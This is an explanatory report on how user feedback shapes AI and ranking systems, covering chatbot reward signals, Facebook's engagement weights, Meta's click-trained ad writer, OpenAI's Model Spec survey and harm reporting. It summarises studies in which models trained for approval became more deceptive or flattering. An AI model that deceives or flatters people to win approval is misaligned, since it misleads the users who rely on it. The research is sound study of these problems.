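An improved reader first checked whether the customer had given a clear verdict on the result. In a test on recorded reactions, it mistook 1.0% of polite complaints and give-ups for success, compared with 15.8% for the earlier version. Four of five runs stayed close to the best possible score for two weeks, but their scores had fallen to between 9 and 22 by day 60. Clear approval was so rare that the assistant learned from only about two attempts a day, though Kongsilp doesn't know whether this caused the decline.

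Even a perfect reader of reactions can't detect a failure that the customer doesn't know about. In a second set of runs, the assistant handled customer service for airlines and shops, and customers could not see whether it had made the right change in the company's database. The reader interpreted their thanks correctly, but 80% of the attempts it accepted were failures. Over 30 days, the share of test tasks completed by the larger of the two models tested fell from 23% to 4%. Training on failures that customers had given thanks for probably doesn't explain the whole drop, since runs that trained only on true successes also fell, to 13%. With three runs of each kind, the gap between 4% and 13% could be chance. The difference was much clearer on airline tasks, where the runs that trained on accepted attempts ended at 2% and those that trained only on true successes ended at 35%.

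The size of these effects may not carry over to commercial chatbots, because the customers were simulated, the models were tiny, and the shopping assistant mostly learned to complete a purchase. A company would also normally test a new version before releasing it and catch a collapse like this. But real customers do thank people for trying, and they often can't check whether a refund or booking has gone through.

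### Where the studies disagree

Liu and colleagues and Don-Yehiya and colleagues (2026) disagree about whether users' complaints help a model write better answers. Both had models write answers with and without the complaint, and in both studies an automated judge did not favour the answers that used it. Liu and colleagues took this as a sign that the complaints were not much help, while Don-Yehiya and colleagues blame the judge. The results with planted errors support Don-Yehiya and colleagues, at least for faults that somebody has described clearly.

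Biased judges may also have affected Liu and colleagues' training results, but they probably do not fully explain them, because GPT-4 scored both tests and complaints helped on one. The bias could have been worse on the harder requests, which GPT-4 was less able to solve itself. Don-Yehiya and colleagues did not train any models in their 2026 study. They showed that a complaint helps to repair the answer it is about, which is much easier than improving answers to other people's questions.

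To settle this, researchers could train two copies of a model on new answers to the same requests, one set written using the users' complaints and the other without them, and test both on problems with checkable answers, such as code that either runs or doesn't. In a similar experiment, Jin and colleagues trained a model on mathematics conversations in which simulated users pointed out the faulty step, and its average accuracy on four reasoning tests rose from 26.5% to 31.8%. But they did not report a version trained on solutions rewritten without the hints, so it's unclear how much the feedback contributed.

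The studies also differ in whose satisfaction they measure. Jin and colleagues used a judge to assess which answer suited a particular user, given that person's history, while Liu and colleagues tested which answer was better in general. Training on a complaint about taste can improve results on the first measure and worsen them on the second. Jin and colleagues analysed the chats of 5,000 WildChat users and found that 50% seemed to prefer full answers and 36% short ones. Training one model on everyone's complaints about length would mostly move its answers toward the taste of whichever group complained more.

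It makes more sense to train the shared model to correct faults that affect everyone, and to store personal preferences only for the users who express them. These preferences seem fairly easy to learn. Kleine Buening and colleagues trained a model on replies from a simulated user who liked short, casual answers, and after 50 exchanges a judge preferred its answers to the original model's more than 85% of the time. When the user's preferences reversed, the model soon adapted. They warn that their method can't distinguish a harmless preference from an attempt to push the model towards unsafe behaviour, so a company would still need to limit what any one user can teach the model.

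## Changing what Facebook's ranking and advertising models are scored on

Facebook's ranking software relies mostly on counts of users' actions, whereas a chatbot company can read a user's complaint and work out what went wrong. The software predicts whether a user will like, share or comment on each post, gives each action a number of points, and shows the highest-scoring posts first. Under the formula Facebook adopted in 2018, a friendly comment and an insult could each earn a post 30 points.

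Over the next three years the company, which renamed itself Meta in 2021, changed the points several times as evidence built up that they rewarded anger. It has also used clicks as a reward signal for a model that writes advertisements. In both cases the company had plenty of feedback, but deciding what that feedback measured was difficult.

### Points for a "meaningful" interaction

Facebook knew before 2018 that popular posts could be unwelcome. According to Facebook's *Using Surveys to Better Understand Viral Stories* (2015), hoaxes attracted many comments and reshares, although users said they would rather see other posts. The company was surveying tens of thousands of people a day and began to rank a viral post lower if a significant number of respondents preferred something else.

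In January 2018, Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced a much bigger change, meant to produce more "meaningful social interactions" (MSI). DW reported that he cited "feedback from our community" about posts from businesses, brands and media. He also cited research suggesting that passively watching videos was worse for people's well-being than interacting with each other, and said he expected people to spend less time on Facebook. Mosseri (2018) wrote for the company in *Bringing People Closer Together* that it would favour posts that start conversations, especially between friends and family.

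Internal documents leaked in 2021 add a commercial reason. In *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, Hagey and Horwitz (2021) of The Wall Street Journal reported that comments, likes and reshares had fallen through 2017 and that people were posting less about their own lives. Staff feared that users would eventually leave. One data scientist later wrote that the teams "never really figured out why metrics declined", though they thought professional video was part of the cause.

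The two accounts are compatible. Time spent on Facebook did fall, as Zuckerberg had predicted, and a company can care about both its users' well-being and its own future. But he did not mention that the new metric was also meant to reverse a decline in activity. Facebook's public statement about emoji reactions was plainly misleading. Merrill and Oremus (2021), in *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'*, a Washington Post article based on leaked documents, report that Facebook told a journalist in 2017 that it weighted these reactions "a little more than likes", when it was weighting them five times as much.

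Under the 2018 point system, a like was worth 1 point. An emoji reaction or a reshare without text was worth 5, and a significant comment or a reshare with text was worth 30. Facebook then multiplied the points by a factor that depended on whether the people involved were friends, strangers or members of the same group. Leaving that factor out, here is how two posts with invented numbers would compare:

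| Response | Points each | Holiday photo | Political quarrel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likes | 1 | 300 | 40 |
| Emoji reactions | 5 | 20 "love" | 60 "angry" |
| Significant comments | 30 | 5 | 40 |
| Total points | | 550 | 1,540 |

The quarrel gets fewer than half as many responses as the photo but almost three times the points. Most of its lead comes from the comments, so even if angry reactions scored zero, it would still outscore the photo by 1,240 to 550.

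To rank posts for a user, the software multiplies points like these by the predicted chance of each interaction. A 2% chance that the user will comment adds 0.6 points (0.02 × 30) to a post's score, more than a 50% chance of a like adds.

### What publishers, parties and users reported

The change worked by Facebook's own measures. Tests in August 2018 showed it had slowed the fall in comments and mostly increased the number of people using Facebook each day. According to one memo, users also got more meaningful and trustworthy posts from people close to them. But when Facebook's data scientists repeatedly surveyed users that summer, many said the quality of their feeds had declined.

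That autumn Jonah Peretti, the chief executive of the publisher BuzzFeed, emailed a Facebook official to complain that the new ranking rewarded divisive posts. A BuzzFeed list about things white people say had drawn 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many from people arguing about race, while BuzzFeed's posts about animals and self-care did poorly. He said his staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform".

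Peretti had an obvious motive to complain, since BuzzFeed's traffic had fallen 13% in the first half of 2018. But political parties told Facebook much the same thing, and some admitted to behaviour that made them look bad. According to an internal report from April 2019, one Polish party's social media team estimated that the new ranking had led it to go from 50% negative posts to 80%. Spanish parties said they had learned that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement. Facebook's researchers heard similar complaints from Taiwan and India.

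This business feedback was valuable because it described an effect that an ordinary A/B test could easily miss. Facebook can give half of its users the old ranking and half the new one, but a political party writes the same posts for everybody. If the new ranking leads the party to write angrier posts, both groups see them, and the comparison understates the harm.

The complaints were good evidence that people who post for a living had noticed what the formula rewarded and were adapting to it. They still did not prove that the formula had made politics nastier. Facebook's spokesman Andy Stone pointed out that partisan divisions had been growing for decades before the company existed.

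### Three cuts to the angry reaction

Facebook had given all its emoji reactions a high weight because it assumed that choosing one took more effort than clicking "like" and showed a stronger feeling. But people click the angry face both when they share the anger of the person who posted and when they are angry at that person. Zuckerberg once encouraged users to click it to show that they disliked something, although clicking it made Facebook show them more posts of that kind.

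Merrill and Oremus trace how its weight fell:

| Period | Value of an angry reaction, in likes | Other reactions |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 5 | 5 |
| 2018 | 4 | 4 |
| 2020 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| From September 2020 | 0 | "Love" and "sad" 2 |

In 2019 Facebook's data scientists found that angry reactions were much more frequent on posts containing misinformation, toxic political content and low-quality news. By July, staff were proposing to cut the value of several reactions to that of a like or to nothing. The company rejected the proposal, and a staff member later wrote that it had chosen caution by not distinguishing between emotions. Another employee offered a reasonable argument against the cut, noting that posts that make people angry might be essential to protests against corrupt governments. Research in 2020 strengthened the case for a cut by showing that users consistently disliked getting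 angry reactions to their own posts.

After Facebook set the angry reaction's weight to zero, company researchers found that users saw less misinformation, disturbing content and graphic violence, and were just as active as before. Facebook adjusted other weights at the same time, so that change may not explain all of the improvement.

The change probably had so little downside because angry reactions made up a small part of the score. Users clicked the angry reaction 429 million times a week and the like button 63 billion times. Even when each angry reaction counted as five likes, angry reactions added only about 3% as much to the score as likes did. They mattered mainly because they were concentrated on bad posts.

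Another change seemed to involve a larger tradeoff. The formula ranked a post higher if the software predicted that people would keep commenting on it and sharing it as it passed from user to user. Early tests showed that weakening this boost reduced the spread of false content, and in spring 2020 Facebook weakened it for posts about health and civic matters. Anna Stepanov, who led the team, proposed doing so more widely. According to her memo, Zuckerberg was open to testing the idea but said, "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact." In August 2021, after user surveys and public criticism, Facebook said it was expanding tests that put less weight on the chance that someone would comment on or share political posts.

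These details come from memos that journalists selected and quoted, and some of the people who wrote them were arguing for changes they wanted. But the company did not dispute the weights. Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, replied that people will exploit any optimisation to some extent and that a team was working to limit this.

### How Facebook ranks posts now

Meta's *Facebook Feed AI system*, updated in June 2026, describes four steps for ranking posts from a user's friends, groups and followed pages. The system gathers the available posts, a simple model picks about 500 of them, larger models predict how the user will respond to each, and the system combines the predictions into a score. The main predictions include whether the user will scroll past a post and whether they would click "Show more" if offered the choice. A separate system suggests posts from accounts the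 user doesn't follow.

In a fuller description, Meta mentions more than 100 prediction models, some of which draw on surveys about whether a post was "worth your time". A post now ranks lower if the models predict that the user will give it an angry reaction, report it or hide it.

The company still uses the idea behind the 2018 formula. One of its most frequently used predictions is how many further comments a post will get if the user comments on or shares it. Since neither description gives the weights, outsiders can't calculate whether a post that starts a quarrel would still rank above a holiday photo.

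### What people click and what they say they want

Researchers outside a company can still compare its ranking with users' own opinions. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) did this for Twitter, now X, with 806 American users in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking would have shown each person, and the researchers also collected the ten newest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then saw all of the tweets in random order, without being told which list each came from, and said for each one whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

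The researchers reported the differences in standard deviations, a measure of how much scores vary. The last column below converts each difference into the approximate chance that a random tweet from Twitter's ranking scores higher than a random tweet from the newest-first list, assuming the scores follow a bell curve. If the lists were the same, that chance would be 50%.

| What participants judged | Difference (standard deviations) | Chance that the ranked tweet scores higher |
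|---|---|---|
| Author's anger, all tweets | +0.47 | 63% |
| Author's anger, political tweets | +0.75 | 70% |
| Author's hostility to the reader's political opponents or allies, as an out-group | +0.24 | 57% |
| Wanting to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 | 52% |
| Wanting to see such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 | 45% |

Twitter's A/B tests had found that people spent more time on the site when it ranked tweets than when it showed the newest first. Yet participants barely preferred the ranked tweets, and for political tweets they preferred the newest. Reading the ranked tweets also made them feel slightly worse about their political opponents. Whether such effects last is less clear. Milli and colleagues cite experiments on Facebook and Instagram in which changing the ranking for up to three months had no significant effect on hostility between parties.

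An obvious remedy is to rank by what users say they want. The researchers simulated this by scoring each of a person's roughly 20 tweets 1, 0 or −1 for "yes", "indifferent" or "no" and keeping the top ten. This list was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's, almost entirely because it left out tweets from the other side and attacks on the reader's own side. The share of tweets attacking the other side stayed about the same.

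People apparently mind hostility mainly when they or their allies are the target. When the researchers broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets, attacks on opponents fell too, and readers did not see more tweets from their own side. The simulation could choose from only 20 tweets, and Twitter's ranking had picked about half of them. With a larger pool, it might have found civil posts from opponents that readers would welcome.

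A more recent audit suggests that replies are a particularly poor guide to what people value. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, asked 715 American X users about their values, such as caring, tradition and security, and used a language model to identify the values expressed in their feeds. The accounts people followed tended to share their values (an average correlation of 0.30), but the posts X's ranking promoted tended to conflict slightly with them (−0.15). Likes and reposts matched users' stated values fairly well, but replies hardly matched them. Among Democrats, the correlation for replies was slightly negative, perhaps because people reply to argue.

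X has weighted a predicted reply up to 27 times as heavily as a predicted like, close to the 30 points that Facebook gave a comment. However, the findings about individual behaviour come from 961 actions by 149 people, and few of those actions were replies. The researchers say that their explanation still needs to be tested in an experiment.

### Training an advertising model on clicks

Advertising seems to offer a simpler goal, because businesses mostly want sales. Meta has a tool that suggests other versions of an advertiser's text. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company trained the tool's model on clicks.

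Advertisers had long tested several texts with the same picture and audience, so Meta could pair the texts and see which had the higher click rate, the share of views that led to a click. It used these pairs to train a reward model that scores new texts, then trained the writing model, AdLlama, to get high scores. The engineers subtracted points for length because the model otherwise tended to write texts that were too long.

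In a ten-week A/B test in early 2024 with 34,849 American advertisers, Meta compared AdLlama with an earlier model that imitated well-written ads. The click rate was 6.7% higher with AdLlama, at about 3.3% of views instead of 3.1%. The plausible range for the increase is roughly 0.7% to 13%, so the test is good evidence of an improvement, but the size of the improvement is very uncertain.

Advertisers also gave feedback through their choices, since the model's text appears only if an advertiser selects it. Those with AdLlama created an average of 19.9 versions of their ads, compared with 16.8 for those without it, although both groups created about the same number of separate ads, so they apparently found AdLlama's suggestions more usable.

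Jiang and colleagues say they use the click rate as a proxy for purchases, which are too rare to train on easily. Suppose two models' ads get 100,000 views each, and clicks rise from 3,100 with the first model to 3,308 with the second. That is a difference of 2.6 standard errors, which chance would seldom produce. If 2% of clicks lead to a purchase, purchases would rise from 62 to 66, which chance could easily produce.

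But more clicks don't necessarily mean more sales. Ad text that hides the price may attract curious people who leave as soon as they see the price. The researchers call the result a substantial improvement in advertisers' return on investment, but they analysed only clicks, views, and the numbers of ads and ad versions. Some of the extra clicks may also have been taken from other advertisers in the test, who were competing for the same users' attention. If so, the benefit would shrink once all advertisers had AdLlama.

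The test also does not show whether AdLlama's texts were less accurate. Advertisers know their products and can catch errors before approving a text, but they also benefit from exaggerations that increase sales.

### Selling to simulated customers

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, looked for this kind of harm. They had two small language models, Qwen and Llama, write sales pitches for electronics, campaign statements for politicians and social media posts about news stories. Another language model played an audience of 20 people with different life stories, who compared two messages at a time and picked one. El and Zou then trained each writing model on the winning messages. In one version, the model also learned to predict the audience's comments.

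GPT-4o then checked the messages for false or misleading claims. These results are for training that included the comments. The gain is the trained model's win rate against the untrained model, minus 50 percentage points.

| Task and model | Gain in wins (points) | Misleading before training | Misleading after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 0.5 | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Sales, Llama | 5.9 | 2.28% | 2.60% |
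| Elections, Qwen | 3.0 | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| Elections, Llama | 4.9 | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Social media, Qwen | 7.5 | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| Social media, Llama | 2.4 | 7.78% | 5.53% |

The paper's summary pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different Llama training runs. The run with the 6.3-point sales gain had a 5.7% rise in deception, and the run with the 14.0% rise had a sales gain of 5.9 points.

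That 14.0% increase, from 2.28% to 2.60%, is also only about three more misleading pitches across 1,024 products. GPT-4o checked each set three times, and in two of those checks the trained and untrained models had the same rate. The result for Qwen's social media posts is much stronger, at roughly 49 misleading posts compared with 17, but Llama's posts on the same task became more accurate.

El and Zou repeated the experiments with an audience described by age, income and similar facts instead of life stories. Misleading sales claims rose again, by 18% on average, and populist language in the election messages also rose again. Election disinformation did not change on average. The experiments show that training for approval can increase deception even when the model is told to be truthful, but the effect depends heavily on the model, the task and the audience.

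The researchers also showed pairs of Llama's product descriptions to people, who preferred the trained model's version in 520 of 925 cases (56.2%). This shows that the training made the pitches more appealing to people, but not that people reward deception. Deception can't explain much of Llama's gain, because even if every additional misleading pitch won its comparison, those pitches would contribute at most about 0.3 points to a gain of 5.9. If GPT-4o caught most of the false claims, a company could probably remove them and lose very few sales.

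A simulated customer never receives the product. In one example, the trained model described a watch case as silicone, although the product description did not mention the material. A real buyer who received a plastic case could return it, complain or leave a bad review, and El and Zou acknowledge that real users might punish invented claims in this way. But a model trained only on clicks would not learn from the return. Meta could check whether AdLlama has this problem by comparing a random sample of its texts, and of the earlier model's, with what the advertisers sell.

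### Using a second measure as a limit

Companies often watch a second measure, called a guardrail metric, to check that improving the first does not cause harm elsewhere. For an advertising model, the guardrail metric could be complaints, returns or the share of audited texts with a false claim.

Suppose the current model gets 310 clicks and 2 complaints per 10,000 views, and a new one gets 330 clicks and 6 complaints. One option is to score each model by its clicks minus a penalty for each complaint. With a penalty of 3 points, the new model wins by 312 to 304, but with a penalty of 10, it loses by 270 to 290. The models tie at 5 points, so whoever sets the penalty is deciding how many clicks a complaint is worth. The other option is a fixed limit, such as 3 complaints per 10,000 views, which the new model exceeds no matter how many clicks it gets.

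With a combined score, a high enough result on the first measure can outweigh the penalty, as Facebook discovered in 2019. When its software classified a post as harmful, it could halve the post's score, which was enough to push a typical post with a score of a few hundred far down the feed. But scores had no upper limit, and a few posts reached a billion, so they stayed at the top of the feed even after their scores were halved.

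Checking a fixed limit on harms is statistically harder than measuring clicks, because harms are usually much rarer. With a million views for each model, a 6.7% rise in clicks is about eight standard errors, which is easy to detect, but a 10% rise in complaints, from 200 to 220, is only about one. A team could truthfully report more clicks and "no significant change in complaints" after a test that had little chance of detecting a rise of that size. A safer rule is to require the top of the margin of error for complaints to be below the limit. With 220 complaints, the margin extends to about 249, or 2.5 per 10,000 views, so this model would pass.

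Surveys can serve as the second measure too. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes a survey that asks randomly chosen viewers how well a short video matches their interests. Meta weights the answers to correct for people who don't respond. When Meta's earlier rule of thumb predicted a match, viewers agreed 48.3% of the time. A model trained on the survey answers raised this to 63.2%. In an A/B test with more than 10 million users, adding the model's predictions to the ranking increased both high survey ratings, by 5.4%, and engagement, by 5.2%.

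The higher ratings are partly to be expected from training on the same survey, as with OpenAI's thumbs-ups. The survey also gives a video only a modest boost or demotion, which a strong prediction of engagement can presumably outweigh.

A second measure is useful only if it can give a different result from the first. *Retentive Relevance*, a study by Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues at Meta, compared three survey questions: whether a video matched the viewer's interests, whether it was worth their time, and whether they were likely to return for more like it. The researchers favoured the third because it best predicted who would come back the next day. That makes it useful for increasing return visits, but a poor safeguard against a feed that people return to and regret.

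Surveys of users also leave out anyone harmed by what users enjoy. Milli and colleagues' participants were content to read attacks on their opponents, so a limit based on their satisfaction would not have protected those opponents. Someone has to decide that such harm counts, and how much engagement to give up to prevent it. At Facebook in April 2020, Zuckerberg made that decision, and he used the guardrail to protect engagement instead. The team's fix for false content could not materially reduce "meaningful social interactions", although nobody had required the 2018 formula to avoid increasing false content.

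## OpenAI's public survey on how its models should behave

Meta surveys viewers about which videos they like, but decides alone which harms its ranking should avoid. OpenAI sought public input on a similar kind of decision in 2025, when it had about 1,000 people judge how a chatbot should answer contested questions. It used their judgements to propose changes to its Model Spec, the public document that sets out how its models should behave. The participants mostly agreed with the existing rules. After the survey, OpenAI clarified its rule on political content, but turned down or postponed two bigger changes that many participants wanted.

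### From a written rule to a model's answer

OpenAI published the first Model Spec in May 2024 and has revised it several times since. It contains some hard rules, such as a ban on helping anyone make biological weapons, and many defaults that users and developers can change. Every rule has a level of authority, which settles conflicts between instructions. For example, the model should mock a user's bald patch if he explicitly asks, because users can override the default against abuse, but it should refuse to explain how to build a bomb whatever the user says.

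Adding a rule to the Model Spec doesn't by itself change how a model behaves. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that the Spec is mainly for people to read and debate, and that engineers need different training methods for different kinds of behaviour. In one method, deliberative alignment, the model learns the text of the relevant rules and practises reasoning about them before it answers. A second model, which is given the rules, then scores the answers, and the score is used as a reward in training. The training can still fail, for instance if the model learns to give the right answers for the wrong reasons and then behaves differently in unfamiliar situations.

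OpenAI therefore tests its models against the document. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes 596 prompts covering 225 clauses. GPT-5 Thinking grades each answer from 1 to 7, and only a 6 or 7 counts as compliance. GPT-4o complied on 72% of the prompts, GPT-5 Thinking on 89% and the later GPT-5.4 Thinking on 87%. GPT-5 Thinking may have favoured its own answers when grading, although its two-point lead over GPT-5.4 Thinking could easily be chance. Guo and Wolfe advise against taking the absolute scores too seriously, because they don't weight the prompts by importance or by how often such questions come up.

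*SpecEval* (2025), an outside audit of 16 models that also used language models as judges, gave OpenAI's GPT-4.1 an average score of 79%. The model scored lower on avoiding political manipulation, one of the rules the survey put in question. For other rules, outsiders may not know whether any test exists. GovAI's *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence* gives the example of OpenAI's safety report on a coding model, which discusses data destruction but does not clearly test whether the model stops to ask for approval when it should.

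### What the participants did

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports that participants lived in 19 countries and originally came from more than 50. About a third lived in the United States, and the rest lived in countries including Mexico, South Africa, the Netherlands, India and Kenya. All could read English, but they could explain their choices in their own language.

Participants took the survey without reading the Model Spec. Each saw between 5 and 20 invented requests to a chatbot, such as whether a universal basic income would help the American economy, or how a manager could legally avoid hiring women. For each request, they ranked four answers that OpenAI had generated to reflect different opinions about the ideal reply, and explained their ranking. They also scored statements about what a good answer should do on a scale from −10 to 10, and could add their own.

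To compare these rankings with the Spec, OpenAI gave GPT-5 Thinking the document and had it rank the same answers. On average, people agreed with the model about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity, and lower on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

The 80% agreement is limited support for the Spec. If it counts pairs of answers, as OpenAI's later study did, random guessing would score 50%. OpenAI also acknowledges that GPT-5 Thinking, which ranked the answers, had learned from data on human preferences, and this may partly explain why its rankings agreed with people's. OpenAI could have checked this by having the same model rank the answers without the Spec. If agreement had stayed near 80%, the original result would have been very little evidence about the Spec.

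### What OpenAI changed, postponed and refused

OpenAI turned the disagreements into proposals in two ways. In the first, a language model looked for patterns in the disagreements, drafted changes to the Spec, and kept those that brought the ranking model into closer agreement with the participants. In the second, a researcher read the responses and drafted the changes, and a language model checked whether participants' written reasons supported them. The researcher noticed things the first method missed, such as that participants would want a chatbot to recognize indirect signs of suicidal intent, but one person can't read the responses of a much larger group.

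Staff then reviewed the proposals. OpenAI distinguished clarifications, which fitted the Spec's existing principles, from changes of principle, and it was less willing to alter rules with higher authority. Summaries by two outside companies, OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025) and LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), agree on the main outcomes:

| Subject | What OpenAI did | Reason |
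|---|---|---|
| Political content for a broad audience | Clarified that models may write it whatever the topic, politician or party | The old wording was unclear |
| Political content tailored to a person or group | Kept the ban, though many participants favoured more of it | Risk of individual targeting on a large scale |
| Erotica for consenting adults | Postponed, though a large share supported it | Safeguards needed more research and product work |

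The new political wording appears in the version of the Spec that OpenAI (2025) published on 27 October. It allows a model to write a speech for a candidate but not a letter that plays on a particular neighbour's insecurities. The restriction applies even when users ask to be persuaded themselves. In one example, a 41-year-old father says he is thinking of voting for Candidate X and asks the model to change his mind. The model should offer general arguments for the other candidate but not tailor them to him, because otherwise anyone could get a targeted message by pretending to be the target. A survey participant who saw only this conversation might reasonably rank the tailored answer first.

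The survey's effect on the erotica rule is doubtful, because OpenAI had known about the demand long before the survey. According to the Spec of 27 October, many users and developers had supported a "grown-up mode" after the Spec's first version in May 2024. The October version still barred models from writing erotica, although Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) reported that month that OpenAI had decided to allow it and that Altman had defended the decision by saying the company was "not the elected moral police of the world".

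In its release notes, OpenAI credits the survey with several improvements in the version of 12 September 2025. The entries for October 2025, December 2025 and August 2026 mention no further changes from the survey. In October 2026 OpenAI reorganised the whole document around five values, but the note on that version, as copied in Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*, mentions none either. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) compares the old and new texts and finds them similar in philosophy and in practice. OpenAI said in March 2026 that it was still investing in this kind of consultation, but there is no public evidence that the survey changed any rule after the first revision.

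### Whom 1,000 people can represent

Americans were overrepresented among the participants compared with the world's population, about 4% of which lives in the United States. Reweighting could correct for this, but it can't supply the views of people who don't read English. The participants also weren't a sample of ChatGPT's customers; OpenAI says only that they varied in how much they used AI.

The group that a survey should represent depends on the rule. Users are the right people to ask how chatty a default answer should be. A rule on political manipulation also protects people who have never used ChatGPT but may receive a letter it wrote, and even a perfectly representative sample of users would leave them out.

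Although the survey had 1,000 participants in total, few of them judged each request. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by OpenAI's researchers, reports an average of about 17 people for each statement about what makes a good answer. If ten of 17 randomly chosen people (59%) prefer an answer, the margin of error is about 23 percentage points, so the true share could be anywhere from 36% to 82%. Five or six of the 17 would be American, which is too few to compare countries on a single request. OpenAI sensibly looked for patterns that recur across dozens of requests, which are much more reliable.

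### A majority view or one that every group accepts

Even a perfect sample would not show what to do when people disagree. In a hypothetical survey, 60 of 100 participants belong to one group and 40 to another, and they consider two rules for political questions.

| Rule | Accepted in the group of 60 | Accepted in the group of 40 | Accepted overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take a side if the evidence favours it | 90% | 20% | 62% |
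| Set out both sides and let the user decide | 60% | 60% | 60% |

Overall, 62% support taking a side (0.6 × 90 + 0.4 × 20 = 62) and 60% support setting out both sides. But four in five members of the smaller group reject taking a side, while most people in each group accept setting out both sides. The result also depends on how many people are recruited from each group. If the groups had 55 and 45 members, support for taking a side would fall to 58.5%, and setting out both sides would win by either method.

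Anthropic and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project used a method of the second kind in 2023. About 1,000 Americans voted on rules for a chatbot and could add rules for others to vote on. The votes revealed two groups with different opinions. The researchers favoured rules that both groups supported, scoring each rule by multiplying the two groups' rates of agreement. In the example above, taking a side would score 0.18 (0.9 × 0.2) and setting out both sides would score 0.36 (0.6 × 0.6). The researchers trained a small model on the resulting constitution and found it less biased on a standard test than a model trained on Anthropic's own constitution. Anthropic later added one principle from the exercise, on disability rights, to the constitution for its Claude models. For the new constitution it published in January 2026, Anthropic sought comments from outside experts and earlier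 versions of Claude.

OpenAI's follow-up relied more on averages. Hitzig and colleagues kept about 15,000 statements, then shortlisted up to four for each request, choosing those with the highest average ratings that didn't conflict with one another. For a request about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, participants had given positive ratings both to leaving out religious commentary and to including relevant Islamic context, but the shortlist contained neither. Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that these lists often reflect the biases of the dominant views among the participants, and they published the full set so that others could combine the ratings differently.

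Participants in OpenAI's survey also never saw the statements that others had added, so each added statement had only its author's rating. The survey therefore could not identify a suggestion that nearly everybody would have supported, whereas the 2023 method could have.

### Do opinions about sample answers predict satisfaction?

Hitzig and colleagues tested whether the statements could predict people's choices between new answers. They brought back 685 of the original participants and recruited 297 new ones from 31 countries. Each participant ranked three answers to each of up to 20 requests, from a set of 140. The answers were the original favourite, a version rewritten to satisfy more of the statements, and a version rewritten simply to be clearer and more helpful.

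Individuals preferred the answer that satisfied more of the statements, with each statement weighted by its rating, a little over 60% of the time. These weighted scores matched the crowd's combined ranking on about 75% of pairs. The second figure can be higher because a combined ranking doesn't reflect minority preferences. If 65% of people prefer one answer, a score that favours it matches the crowd's ranking but the preferences of only 65% of individuals.

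The results also held for the new participants, so the statements capture something more general than the tastes of the people who wrote them. But everyone was still reading answers to an invented person's questions. Because the chatbot wasn't flattering them, they may have noticed flattery more easily than the users whose thumbs ratings misled OpenAI in April 2025. However, they also didn't have to use the answers themselves. Someone might rank a cautious reply first in a survey but be tired of such replies after a week of using the chatbot.

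OpenAI could test a rule by running an A/B test of two models trained on Specs that differ only in that rule, then asking both groups of users a month later how well the chatbot had served them. This would work for a rule about tone or balance, but not for one about tailored political messages, because the satisfied users may be the ones doing harm.

OpenAI similarly notes that participants in its own survey judged each answer in isolation, so they could support erotica without considering children's safety, or a persuasive letter without considering what would happen if a campaign sent a million of them. This is a good reason not to treat their support as decisive, but it isn't evidence that the ban is right. For that, OpenAI would need research on how well such messages work and how people would misuse them.

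### Who chose the questions

OpenAI selected the requests from 12 parts of the Spec that it thought people could reasonably disagree about. This used participants' time efficiently, but the 80% agreement rate applies only to the requests OpenAI chose. The rate would presumably have been lower with more requests about sex and politics, and higher with more about factual accuracy. Participants also could not say that another subject mattered more to them.

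OpenAI then interpreted the answers and decided which proposals to adopt, without asking participants whether the final wording matched what they had meant. It admits that a process with so many automated steps may not be legitimate enough. Because the company is responsible for what its models do, it can't reasonably promise to adopt whatever a survey favours. But if it accepts clarifications and can refuse any change of principle, the survey is a consultation, and public agreement with the Spec is weak evidence that the public helped to write it.

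Publishing the data was a safeguard because it lets outsiders check whether OpenAI interpreted the responses fairly. In another round, the company could let participants propose some of the questions, state in advance how much support would trigger a formal review of a rule, and show the same participants its proposed wording. If it still refused a popular change, it could publish its reasons alongside the level of support in each group.

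## Testing the public's reports of harm for a pattern

In its survey, OpenAI could ask only about problems it had already thought of. People harmed by an AI system may know about other problems, but one person can seldom tell a faulty system from bad luck. If a bank's software rejects a woman's loan application, for example, she can't see whether it also rejects similar applicants unusually often.

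Dai and colleagues propose a remedy called aggregated individual reporting. Anyone affected by a particular system can report a bad experience. An organisation combines the reports as they arrive and acts on the patterns it finds.

### Who reports, who collects and what follows

AI systems can affect people who don't use them. A report might come from a patient whose doctor uses an AI scribe, or from someone whose partner has spent two weeks talking to a chatbot that calls the partner a "chosen one".

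The company that runs the system can collect the reports, and so can a client, like the hospital system whose doctors commented on their scribe, or an outside body. The company knows when it changed the model and can fix it, but it can also ignore the findings. An outside body can't change the system, but it can go to the press or to court. Dai and colleagues give these examples, of which only the vaccine system exists:

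| System | Who may report | Who collects | Finding that triggers action | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccines in the US | Patients and others | Two federal agencies | A health problem appears more often than usual | Further research and public notice |
| A bank's loan software | Loan applicants | A non-profit | One group suffers disproportionate harm | Gathering evidence for a discrimination case |
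| ChatGPT | Its users | OpenAI | Widespread dangerous behaviour, such as extreme flattery | Rollback and a review of the company's tests |

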